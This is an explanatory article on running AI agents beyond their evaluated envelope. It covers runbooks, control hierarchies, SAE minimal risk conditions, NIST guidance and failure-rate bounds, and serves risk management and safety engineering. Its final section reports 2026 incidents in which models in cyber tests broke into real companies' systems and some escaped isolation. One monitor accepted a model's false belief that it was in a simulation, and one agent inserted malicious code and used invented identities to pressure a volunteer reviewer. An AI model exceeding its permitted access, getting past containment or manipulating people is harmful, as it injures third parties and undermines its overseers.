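# Operating AI systems outside the conditions they were evaluated for: procedures and compensating controls

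## What evaluations establish and what operating procedures are for

In an evaluation of an AI system, testers give the system tasks or situations, record what it does and compare the results with a standard they chose beforehand. Some evaluations measure whether the system can do a job. Others look for harm along the way, such as a program finishing its task but deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. Organisations then use the system in conditions that rarely match those of the test exactly, and they need operating procedures to manage the difference.

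Suppose a company owns a coding agent, which is an AI model that can take a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools to write and run code. The agent has passed tests on tasks of up to four hours in a staging environment, a copy of the company's systems that no customer depends on. During the tests, the agent had no internet access and only one copy of it was running. The company now wants it to migrate a live database, which means moving records to a new system while customers are using them, and expects the job to take twelve hours.

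The test results are weak evidence about whether the agent will fail at this job, though nothing in them suggests that it will. If the agent had a constant 1% chance of a serious mistake each hour, it would get through a four-hour test without one about 96% of the time and a twelve-hour job about 89% of the time. The constant rate is an assumption that four-hour tests cannot check, because a small error in the third hour may not matter until the ninth. Mistakes are also more serious in the live database, where a customer's order may be lost for good, than in staging, where an engineer can reset the copy and try again.

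A good result therefore supports use only under conditions like those of the test. In its voluntary guidance on AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise asks organisations to demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to those of its deployment, and to document how far results generalise beyond the conditions under which they developed the technology (*AI RMF Core*, 2023). The evaluated envelope is the set of operating conditions for which tests give evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. Operating conditions include everything about a deployment that can change its risk, even the number of staff on shift.

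The tested conditions also include the safeguards, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. The coding agent's safeguards include its lack of internet access and a recent backup of the database. Safeguards present during a test are part of what the test measured, so the agent's good behavior without internet access is no evidence of how it behaves with access. If the migration turns out to need a connection to an outside host, allowing that connection both removes a safeguard and takes the agent outside the tested conditions.

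Testers can go some way beyond normal use. NASA's *Off Nominal Testing*, a guide for the agency's software engineers, covers out-of-bounds values, failure scenarios and functions that must not work. Such tests widen the range of conditions for which there is evidence, but that range still has limits, and someone has to know what to do beyond them.

### Runbooks

A runbook is a written procedure that tells operators what to do, in what order and on whose authority when a stated condition arises. The word comes from computer operations, where the staff of large shared machines kept a book of instructions for running jobs and restarting failed ones. Software teams now use it for the page an engineer opens when an alarm goes off. Hazardous industries have long used similar procedures under other names, such as the emergency operating procedures of a nuclear control room or the checklists pilots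 use for engine failures. The person on duty has little time and probably did not design the system, so people with more time and knowledge work out the response in advance.

NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems, SP 800-53, briefly describes what such a procedure needs. As Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* reproduces it, an organisation names the failures it is concerned about and a procedure for each. The procedure alerts the operators and then gives them specific instructions, which may be to restore settings, shut processes down, restart the system, contact a designated person or do nothing. An instruction to do nothing is useful because it shows operators that leaving the system alone is a deliberate choice and that the case was not overlooked.

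A related entry in the catalogue covers safe modes. Organisations that run critical systems, such as nuclear plants and air traffic control, can specify conditions under which a system switches to a predefined mode that permits fewer operations. According to Open Security Architecture, either the system or a person may trigger the switch. A safe mode for the coding agent could be read-only access to the database, which would let it report its progress but not alter records.

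For the migration, a runbook might instruct the engineer on duty to pause the agent at the end of the current table once four hours have passed, call the head of the database team and wait for her decision. This is useful, but it depends on the engineer watching the clock and the head of the team answering the phone.

### Engineering and administrative controls

Established safety practice ranks measures that depend on people below those that do not. The *Hierarchy of Controls* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes for workplaces ranks five kinds of action by their general effectiveness. Elimination removes the hazard, and substitution replaces it with something safer. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from the worker. Administrative controls are work practices that reduce exposure, such as training, job rotation or limits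 on who may enter an area. Protective equipment ranks last.

The ranking is based on how much human effort each measure requires. The upper three kinds control exposure "without significant human interaction", in CDC's words, while the lower two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. For example, a saw guard works just as well at the end of a double shift, when tired workers are less likely to follow a rule about where to put their hands.

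In AI, an engineering control limits what a system can do regardless of what people or the system decide. Examples include removing a permission or issuing database credentials that expire after four hours. An administrative control works through rules and people, such as a second approval, a staffing requirement, a limit on who may use the system, or an instruction to check on the agent every hour. The top of the hierarchy, elimination and substitution, also applies, but owners who are keen on their agent tend to skip it. The company could eliminate the hazard by not doing the migration, or substitute a conventional migration script that an engineer can read in full before anyone runs it.

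The analogy is limited because CDC wrote its hierarchy for hazards like solvents and blades, which do not act on the barriers around them. CDC says a good engineering control prevents users from modifying or interfering with it. A coding agent might itself interfere with a control, because it writes and runs software. If the agent's permissions let it change a restriction, the restriction is much closer to a rule than to a guard. CDC also says a control should operate without getting in the way of the work. The expiring credentials look less attractive by this standard, because they could cut the agent off with half of the records moved.

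CDC describes administrative controls as helpful while an employer is putting better controls in place. People are often in that position when they must decide right away about a system that nobody has tested for the job. Either kind of control may then serve as a compensating control, meaning a substitute measure, if it actually offsets the risk left when a required safeguard or piece of evidence is missing.

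### The operational design domain and the minimal risk condition

Driving automation has the best developed answer to what state the work should be in when the engineer pauses the agent or the credentials expire. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) sets out a vocabulary for driving automation and a taxonomy of six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). It defines the operational design domain as the set of conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. These can include geography, weather, time of day and road features. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle for use only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

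An operational design domain describes the conditions a developer designed a system for, but the system may not have been tested in all of them. For example, a developer can design a car for rain and never test it in rain. The boundary of the domain is also not sharp. SAE describes a highway feature that needs visible lane markings. When the markings fade for a short stretch, the feature continues for a while with the help of its digital map and the vehicle ahead. When they disappear for longer, it asks the human to take over. In SAE's scheme, the driving system itself determines when such a change is serious enough to need a response, which would be difficult for a coding agent.

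The response, or fallback, is how a task continues or ends when the AI system can no longer be relied on for it. In a car, either someone takes over the driving or the vehicle goes to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The previous edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2018), had only "a condition", without the words "stable, stopped".

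Levels 3 and 4 differ in who performs the fallback. At level 3 the system does all of the driving within its domain, but a person must remain ready to step in. That person need not watch the road but must be receptive to a request to intervene. After the request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then resumes driving, or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition if that seems necessary. At level 4 the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help. SAE's example is a driverless vehicle in a city centre that suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. A level 3 feature that sometimes manages to park itself is still level 3, because it cannot guarantee the result throughout its domain. SAE's document is a classification and imposes no duties, but a developer who claims a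 level also claims that the system meets the requirements for that level.

SAE also notes that driving and fallback are distinct functions, and that a system capable of one is not necessarily capable of the other. The same distinction matters for the coding agent. Its owner knows that it can finish four-hour tasks, but may never have tested whether it can abandon a twelve-hour task in an orderly way.

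A 2022 post at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out a gap in the definition of the minimal risk condition. SAE allows the condition to be a stop in the vehicle's current path and to vary with the type of failure, which leaves it unclear whether a stop in a lane of moving traffic counts. The post distinguishes the state that the system can reach, given its own faults, from the state that it should reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane is both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, a stop in the lane may be the best that the system can manage, but a working system would have reached the shoulder, so the system has failed. Without the distinction, any system that reliably stops somewhere would qualify as level 4, and level 3 would cease to exist. The post concedes that the line between the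 driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since it is unclear, for example, whether a brake actuator is part of the system. The argument is still persuasive, and it also applies to AI agents, whose owners need to define a safe state that doesn't depend on where the agent happens to stop.

Regulators have not closed this gap. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving, which requires performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under proposed guidance to the rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end fully stopped with the parking brake on, but the guidance does not specify how it should get there. Two months before the adoption, SAE International commented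 in *ADS* (2026) that the draft's reporting duties would not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached its end state in an unsafe place; the draft also did not define an unsafe place.

*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a safety case limited to an operational design domain is valid only if the vehicle has ways of staying inside the domain, and that developers need a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because systems degrade in different ways. An AI system migrating a database would need such a hierarchy too. The best end state might be a pause between two tables with every record accounted for. The next best might be a return to the backup, which would lose whatever customers had entered since it was made. Stopping immediately in the middle of a table, like stopping a car in its lane, is sometimes the right choice, but requests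 would keep reaching the half-migrated database.

### What NIST asks of AI systems in general

NIST has extended the idea of safe failure to all kinds of AI systems. In Measure 2.6 of its AI Risk Management Framework, it asks an organisation to demonstrate that a system is safe and that its residual risk stays within the organisation's tolerance. Residual risk is what remains once all controls are in place, and someone must accept or refuse it. NIST also asks the organisation to demonstrate that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits", and elsewhere in the framework it asks organisations to document those limits.

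NIST's companion Playbook suggests ways to do this. The copy of its text in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.6* recommends stress-testing a system beyond its known limitations and using "chaos engineering", which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds. It also recommends that organisations document the range of conditions under which they have shown the system to fail safely, try to widen that range over time, rehearse their incident response plans, and measure how long a response takes.

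All of this is sensible, but nearly all of it concerns testing, monitoring and record-keeping. The Playbook entry has no counterpart to the minimal risk condition. It does not specify what a safe failure looks like for a given kind of system, or whether a person or the system should carry it out. Some of the vagueness is probably unavoidable in guidance that has to fit both a hospital triage tool and a warehouse robot, and NIST warns in the *AI RMF Playbook* that it is neither a checklist nor a set of steps. Operators of critical infrastructure may get more specific advice. NIST is revising the framework, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile that will direct these operators towards particular practices.

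For now the owner of the coding agent has to supply the missing part. She can treat the migration as level 3, which requires an engineer who understands the database to be awake and reachable in the ninth hour. The agent must then be able to hold the work steady until that engineer has read enough to take over, which will take more than a few seconds. Or she can treat it as level 4 and let the agent run overnight alone. In that case she needs evidence that it can bring a half-finished migration to a safe stop without help, which her four-hour tests in staging do not provide.

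## Which conditions an evaluation covers

To find out how far her tests reach, the owner of the coding agent first has to describe a deployment precisely. She can do this with a condition vector, which is a list with one value for each operating condition, such as the model version, the tools and the length of the task. In these terms, the evaluated envelope is the set of condition vectors for which evidence supports the claim that risk stays below a stated limit. In symbols,

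E = {c : the evidence supports R(c) < L}

where c is a condition vector, R(c) is the risk of running the system under those conditions, and L is the limit.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so the risk limit needs a unit, such as dollars of expected loss per task. The evaluation also needs a standard for when test results support the claim that risk is below the limit, such as 95% confidence. The same tests cover a wider range of conditions for a company that accepts an expected loss of $100 per task than for one that accepts $10. A claim that an agent has been evaluated therefore means little unless it includes the limit and the standard.

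The envelope describes the evidence about a system. If the coding agent is already safe on twelve-hour tasks, more testing would enlarge the envelope without changing the agent. The envelope can also shrink suddenly, for example if an engineer discovers that the tests scored some failures as successes.

### The coding agent's dimensions

For the coding agent, the vector might have eight dimensions.

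| Dimension | In the tests | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Current release | Current release |
| Tools | Code editor, command line, database client | The same |
| Permissions | Read and write in staging | Read and write in the live database |
| Task length | Up to four hours | About twelve hours |
| Copies running | One | One |
| Users | Evaluation team | Database team |
| Safeguards | No internet access; engineers can reset the data | No internet access; a recent backup |
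| Staffing | A tester watching throughout | One engineer on call overnight |

The migration matches the tests in only three of the eight rows. Task length can change the risk by itself, as OpenAI found with a long-running model. Here, a twelve-hour job also runs into the night, when fewer people are at work. The users matter because the evaluation team wrote careful instructions, whereas a busy database engineer may just ask the agent to clean up the old tables.

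People usually choose the dimensions of the vector before anyone has tested whether they matter. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, warn that people choose dimensions that make sense to people. Fog and rain make it hard for a human driver to see, but may not be what causes an image classifier to make mistakes. In one of their examples, a classifier labelled street art on a building as a bus. They propose probing the model to discover which conditions it can handle, though they say they do not know how feasible this is.

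### How the envelope differs from related terms

The training distribution is the range of data a model learned from. A model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in the cold, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). But a model can learn from winter data without anyone testing it in winter. Training on a condition is a reason to expect good results, but a test is still needed to check for them.

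The intended use is what the owner wants to use the system for. The migration is an intended use of the coding agent, but it lies outside the envelope.

The operational design domain can be wider than the envelope, as when a developer designs a car for rain but never tests it in rain. It can also be narrower. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can physically get through a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed there at certain hours under hospital policy. Those hours fall outside its design domain even if tests show that it would not hit anyone.

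Writers on automated laboratories also use the term "safety envelope", but with a different meaning. *Safe-SDL* (2026) uses it for the region from which a system is guaranteed to stay within valid operation whatever permissible action it takes next. That is a much stronger claim than saying that tests went well under certain conditions.

In the standard definition, which Ryan and McDermid quote, a safety case is "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. The argument rests on assumptions, some of which may be untested. The case for the migration might assume that the on-call engineer answers within ten minutes. That may well be true, but it is not part of the evaluated envelope unless someone has checked by calling her at night.

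### Why coverage is thin

If the owner limits each of her eight dimensions to three values, such as one, four or twelve hours for task length, she has 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations to test. One four-hour test of each would take 26,244 hours, or about three years if she ran them one after another.

She could save time by testing pairs of conditions. Her dimensions give only 252 pairs of values, and each test covers 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests could include every pair at least once. They would miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine, and one test of each pair is very little evidence.

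Evaluators can calculate a 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate from a run of successes. If the system fails at a constant rate p, the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

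For 300 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that fails once in every hundred tasks would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many tasks the agent will run. The expected number of failures is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out for queries to language models. If the company runs 10,000 tasks a month, passing all 300 tests is compatible with an expected 100 failures a month.

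Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of about 1%. Seven of the eight test suites she examined have at least that many prompts. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 to the same standard takes 29,956 tests. She advises developers to publish the bound that their results support, which takes no additional resources.

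The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which they rarely are. Test writers often produce ten variations on one idea, and a system that handles the first will probably handle the rest. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 300 tests came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 158 independent tests, and the bound would rise to roughly 1.9%. The correction is approximate, but omitting it always makes the system look better than the tests justify.

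Published results can be even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result from repeated runs of a single task and an Anthropic result that counts tasks the model attempted 30 times each. Neither the number of runs nor the number of tasks can simply replace n in the formula.

A more serious limitation is that the bound holds only for the distribution the testers sampled. Kaur shows that a clean result places no upper bound on the failure rate in use without an assumption connecting the test conditions to the conditions of use, because every failure could lie in a region the tests hardly covered. She also compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real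 queries. This is not very surprising, since most people do not ask chatbots for anything harmful, and Kaur notes that the test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write.

Even within the sampled distribution, the bound applies to the average failure rate over all conditions, and the rate under one condition may be much higher. Suppose one task in 200 involves a table with an unusual date format, and the agent ruins every such table. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, and it has about a 22% chance of passing all of 300 randomly chosen tests. If it does, the owner could truthfully report a bound of 1%, even though the agent fails every time it encounters that date format.

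Testers can also bound the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before, using a method from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026). The bound stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop as soon as it drops below their chosen threshold. The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, using a language model to identify the failures and sorting them into 538 kinds. The probability of a new kind of failure started at about 15%, and the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that it had fallen below 10%. It would presumably have fallen faster with broader categories, but the result still suggests that coding agents fail in a great many ways.

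The method allows testers to sample some tasks more often than users will request them, provided that they know the ratio between the two frequencies and that it has an upper limit. The ratio has no upper limit for a condition that never appears in testing. Li and colleagues also point out that their bound does not account for how severe the unseen failures would be.

### Hard cases

Suppose the owner has tested the agent with internet access but only permission to read the database, and with permission to write but no internet access. She now wants to allow both. Each value appears in her test records, but the envelope is a set of whole vectors, and she has not tested this one. The combination also creates a new danger, because the agent could follow a bad instruction from a web page and alter records. The combination stays outside the envelope until she tests it or has good evidence that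 the two conditions do not interact.

Sometimes the inputs are familiar and only the stakes are higher. For example, the agent might migrate the same table with the same instructions, first in staging and then in the live database. A failure costs $100 of an engineer's time in staging and $50,000 of lost orders in the live database. At the 1% bound, the expected loss per task is at most $1 in staging but could be $500 in the live database. If the limit is $10, the live migration is outside the envelope even if the agent behaves identically in both. For the same reason, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* argues that a run without failures limits risk only when combined with a model of what failures cost. The agent may also behave differently in the live database, since some models can detect that they are being evaluated and act differently.

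A minor model update is harder to classify. Read strictly, the definition puts every new version outside the envelope, because the model version is one of the dimensions and nobody has tested the new value. This seems excessive for an update that corrects a spelling mistake in an error message, but developers cannot easily tell from the size of a change how much it will affect behavior. Ryan and McDermid note that retraining a model to fix one gap may substantially change the conditions it can handle, and the National Academies observe that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data a model receives. A reasonable compromise is for the owner to repeat a sample of the old tests on the new version, if she states how little a small sample establishes. Thirty repeats without a failure give a bound of about 10% on the failure rate, so to restore the original 1% bound she has to assume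 that most of the old evidence carries over.

When many copies run at once, even 300 clean tests of a single copy may be of limited help. If forty copies work on unrelated tasks, the owner can easily calculate the effect, which is about forty times as many failures. If the copies share a database, they can also fail in ways that one copy cannot, for example when two of them each wait for the other to release a table. Li and colleagues leave interacting agents to future work. Many copies can also overwhelm the people who supervise them. This happened during a blackout in San Francisco, when robotaxis encountered dark traffic signals, a familiar condition, at an untested scale.

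A hospital might buy a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and use it on children, although the developer validated it only on adults. The evaluation does not cover children, even if the seller intended the model for all patients and the training data included children. Adding a few children to the validation data would not help much. If six of 300 patients were children and the model was right about all six, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for children would still be 39%. However, any patient described in enough detail belongs to some group that is absent from the data, so the hospital has to rely on medical knowledge to decide that age matters for chest X-rays and that a patient's surname, for example, does not.

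### Two ways to describe the conditions

In a position paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed that developers and auditors describe general AI systems by an operational design domain. Most audits, she argued, examine a system's general properties without considering where anyone will use it, and a general model has so many uses that nobody can assess its risk this way. Her scheme has five categories:

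- the application, such as law or human health
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system processes and the humans who are supposed to supervise it
- the "vector", meaning the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise or spread
- protected characteristics of the people affected, such as age, disability and language
- the organisation's assets, such as its data, computing power and money

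An assessor goes through every category for each intended use, including those that do not look risky, and rates each hazard by its probability and severity.

The scheme would have caught the problem with the pneumonia model, because age is on the list. It is less suited to the coding agent. Khlaaf wrote it in early 2023, before companies commonly gave models long tasks to do alone, and it has no entry for task length or the number of copies, though she encourages organisations to add their own entries. More importantly, the list does not show which conditions anyone has tested. An owner would have to add the evidence for each entry, and would probably find that many have none.

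Khlaaf also raises an objection that affects the 3/n bound. Engineers can measure how often a hardware part fails at random, but software failures are systematic, because they have a cause in the design and recur whenever the conditions for them arise. She therefore considers it a mistake to measure software safety through random failures. The bound still holds if the randomness is understood to come from the choice of tasks, so that a 1% failure rate can mean that the agent always fails on 1% of tasks. But the rate then depends on both the agent and the mix of tasks, and a different mix can have a very different rate.

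Where experts cannot write down the conditions in advance, they may be able to derive them from records. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center. Each recorded condition is a point in a space of quantities such as speed and altitude. Around every point xᵢ, the method places a smooth bump αᵢ, which is 1 at the point itself and declines towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, it then combines the bumps into a single score:

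α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

The score is close to 1 if x is very near one recorded point or fairly near several. A condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using held-back recorded points, so that the domain would wrongly exclude no more than, for example, 10% of similar points. If they know that certain conditions are outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby bumps until those conditions score low.

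The researchers tested the method on preliminary versions of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They used 622,110 recorded states for its vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal one, and compared the derived domains with the known correct ones. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the domain were inside it, whereas accepting every point would have been right 79% of the time for the vertical component and 74% for the horizontal one. However, with the threshold set as above, the method recognised only 59% of the points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, mainly because the recorded flights had never visited large parts of either.

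A method that errs in this direction is useful for safety because it seldom claims coverage that does not exist. A simpler technique draws the tightest shape without dents or holes around all the data, which assumes that anything between tested conditions is also fine. When Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data, the simpler technique wrongly accepted 55% of points in that region, while theirs accepted 4%. This difference is a good reason not to assume that two conditions tested separately are also covered in combination.

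The derived domain shows where the data are dense but, as the researchers say, not which conditions are safe, so it is still not an evaluated envelope. If pilots had often flown in a dangerous condition without an accident, the method would include that condition in the domain. The domain would be closer to an evaluated envelope if every recorded point were a test with a known result. The method is also hard to apply to the coding agent, because it relies on distances between conditions, and there is no obvious distance between permission to read a database and permission to change it.

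### General-purpose models

All of this assumes that the list of conditions can be completed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) concedes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, though weather, speeds and types of road can at least be named. Conditions are harder to specify in other fields. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) asks testers to specify a bounded mission for each AI agent, but accepts that a contested battlefield can't be described the way roads can. General-purpose models can be asked to do anything that a person can type. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) includes command-line coding agents in this group, since they can edit files, run commands and use the internet for a wide range of tasks. On this view, evaluation covers so small a part of such a system's possible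 uses that it is hardly worth defining which conditions were evaluated.

Khlaaf answers with an analogy to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle. Likewise, an organisation can set limits on a particular deployment without first solving the problem for every use of the model. The owner of the coding agent can limit its permissions to one database, its tools to a few operations and its users to five named engineers. This answer is convincing for a narrow deployment, such as a customer service agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50. Such an agent can do serious harm in only a few ways, and its owner can test them all.

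The answer is weaker for the coding agent. Listing a command line as one of its tools hardly limits it, because a command line lets the agent run almost any program on the machine. Limits on what an agent can do also do not restrict what it may read. A customer's record can contain any text, including text written to mislead the agent. Restrictions also remove some of the benefit of a general-purpose agent, which the company chose so that it would not have to specify every operation beforehand.

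A closed list can also be too long to test, as the 6,561 combinations were. The owner could replace the command line with ten approved database operations and test each one thoroughly, but the agent could still combine them in 100,000 sequences of five. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest adding a safety margin around the expected conditions but call the validation of design domains an open research question.

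## When actual operating conditions differ from those assumed

The owner of the coding agent believes that her test machines had no internet access and expects the same during the migration, but she has probably checked neither. Assumptions like these can fail in three ways. They can be false from the start without anyone knowing, they can become false later, or people can set them aside on purpose, often for a good reason, and forget to replace the protection that depended on them.

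The remedy for a false assumption depends on when and why it became false. A check before work starts will expose an assumption that is already false, but someone has to repeat the check to catch one that becomes false later. When people set an assumption aside on purpose, they already know that it no longer holds, so instead of checking it they need to work out what relied on it and put something else in its place.

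All three failures occurred in cybersecurity tests of AI models in 2026. The testers were themselves operating powerful systems, and the tests went wrong because they had misjudged the operating conditions.

### Assumptions that were never true

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the network to retrieve hidden information. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor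 that built the test environments, and says that neither company knew the machines had internet access.

Anthropic was running the models without its usual misuse filters and monitoring to measure what they could do. It says this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Isolation was therefore supposed to be the main protection for outsiders, apart from the models' own safety training, but the models were not isolated.

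Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

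The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed any of them until 23 July. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the assumption had been false for about six months. The July review had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

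Other laboratories had made the same assumption about the same contractor. Meta disclosed in early August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation's systems during a capture-the-flag test, and confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). A letter from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) summarises reports that Irregular had failed to block internet access.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies during Irregular's tests in May. Irregular told Google in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, and Google made the matter public only after questions from The Wall Street Journal. Google said that the model stopped each time it recognised a real company's systems and that no damage resulted. Three large laboratories relied on the same supplier, so their shared belief that the environments were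 offline was not much evidence that they were.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor's account. Its engineers had invented a company name for one scenario and, as usual, searched for real companies that used it, but they missed a little-known web domain. The models' instructions included the correct internal addresses of the simulated target, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The incidents were hard to spot in the logs because a model working as intended in such a test also produces a long record of attempted break-ins. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of evaluations.

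Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different one. The disagreement affects what needs fixing. If one scenario was at fault, a better search for company names might be enough. If several were, the main problem is the open connection, which changing the name would not have closed.

News reports often described the models as having escaped, as Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* does in its title. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular insisted there had been no "sandbox escape", meaning an escape from an isolated environment for running untrusted software. If the connection was already open, testing whether the machines could reach an outside host would have exposed the mistake before the first run.

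That test might have found nothing wrong in the incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. The isolation OpenAI relied on was in place, but several of its models got past it and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the isolation was strong enough for those models. Whether isolation is strong enough is much harder to check than whether a connection is open, and the answer can change with each new model.

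In July, Anthropic thought the models had mostly been misled. They had been told there was no internet, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior doesn't match what its developers intend. It later withdrew that view. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's behavior hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped by itself continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its good behavior may have been luck.

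Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. An operator should therefore not rely on an agent, or on a monitor that depends on the agent's account, to discover that the operator's description of the conditions is wrong.

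Most of these findings come from Anthropic's investigation of itself. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The companies have since changed their procedures. Anthropic says it has isolated its test environments better, extended its monitoring and set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. It has also added a deliberately misconfigured challenge to its tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and set up a team to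 challenge the company's assumptions. It also plans to agree in writing with customers on each test's setup and assumptions. Google worked with Irregular to change the testing process. Anthropic also lists precautions that might have prevented the incidents. The easiest is to check every route to the internet before an evaluation begins.

The coding agent's owner has another reason to make this check. If her staging environment had an open connection she did not know about, the agent may have passed its tests by downloading missing software. It would then fail in the live environment, where the connection is blocked. She would have recorded the two sets of conditions as matching, even though she had never tested the agent offline.

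### Assumptions that someone sets aside

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and had the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behavior, switched off. A human attacker has internet access and no such filters, so a test without internet access or with the classifiers on could underestimate what a model can do. The agents also needed the internet to download tools.

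AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes. The reviewer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

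On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. AISI then declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had terminated every run and isolated the machines. But the alert came up to three days after the behavior began, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

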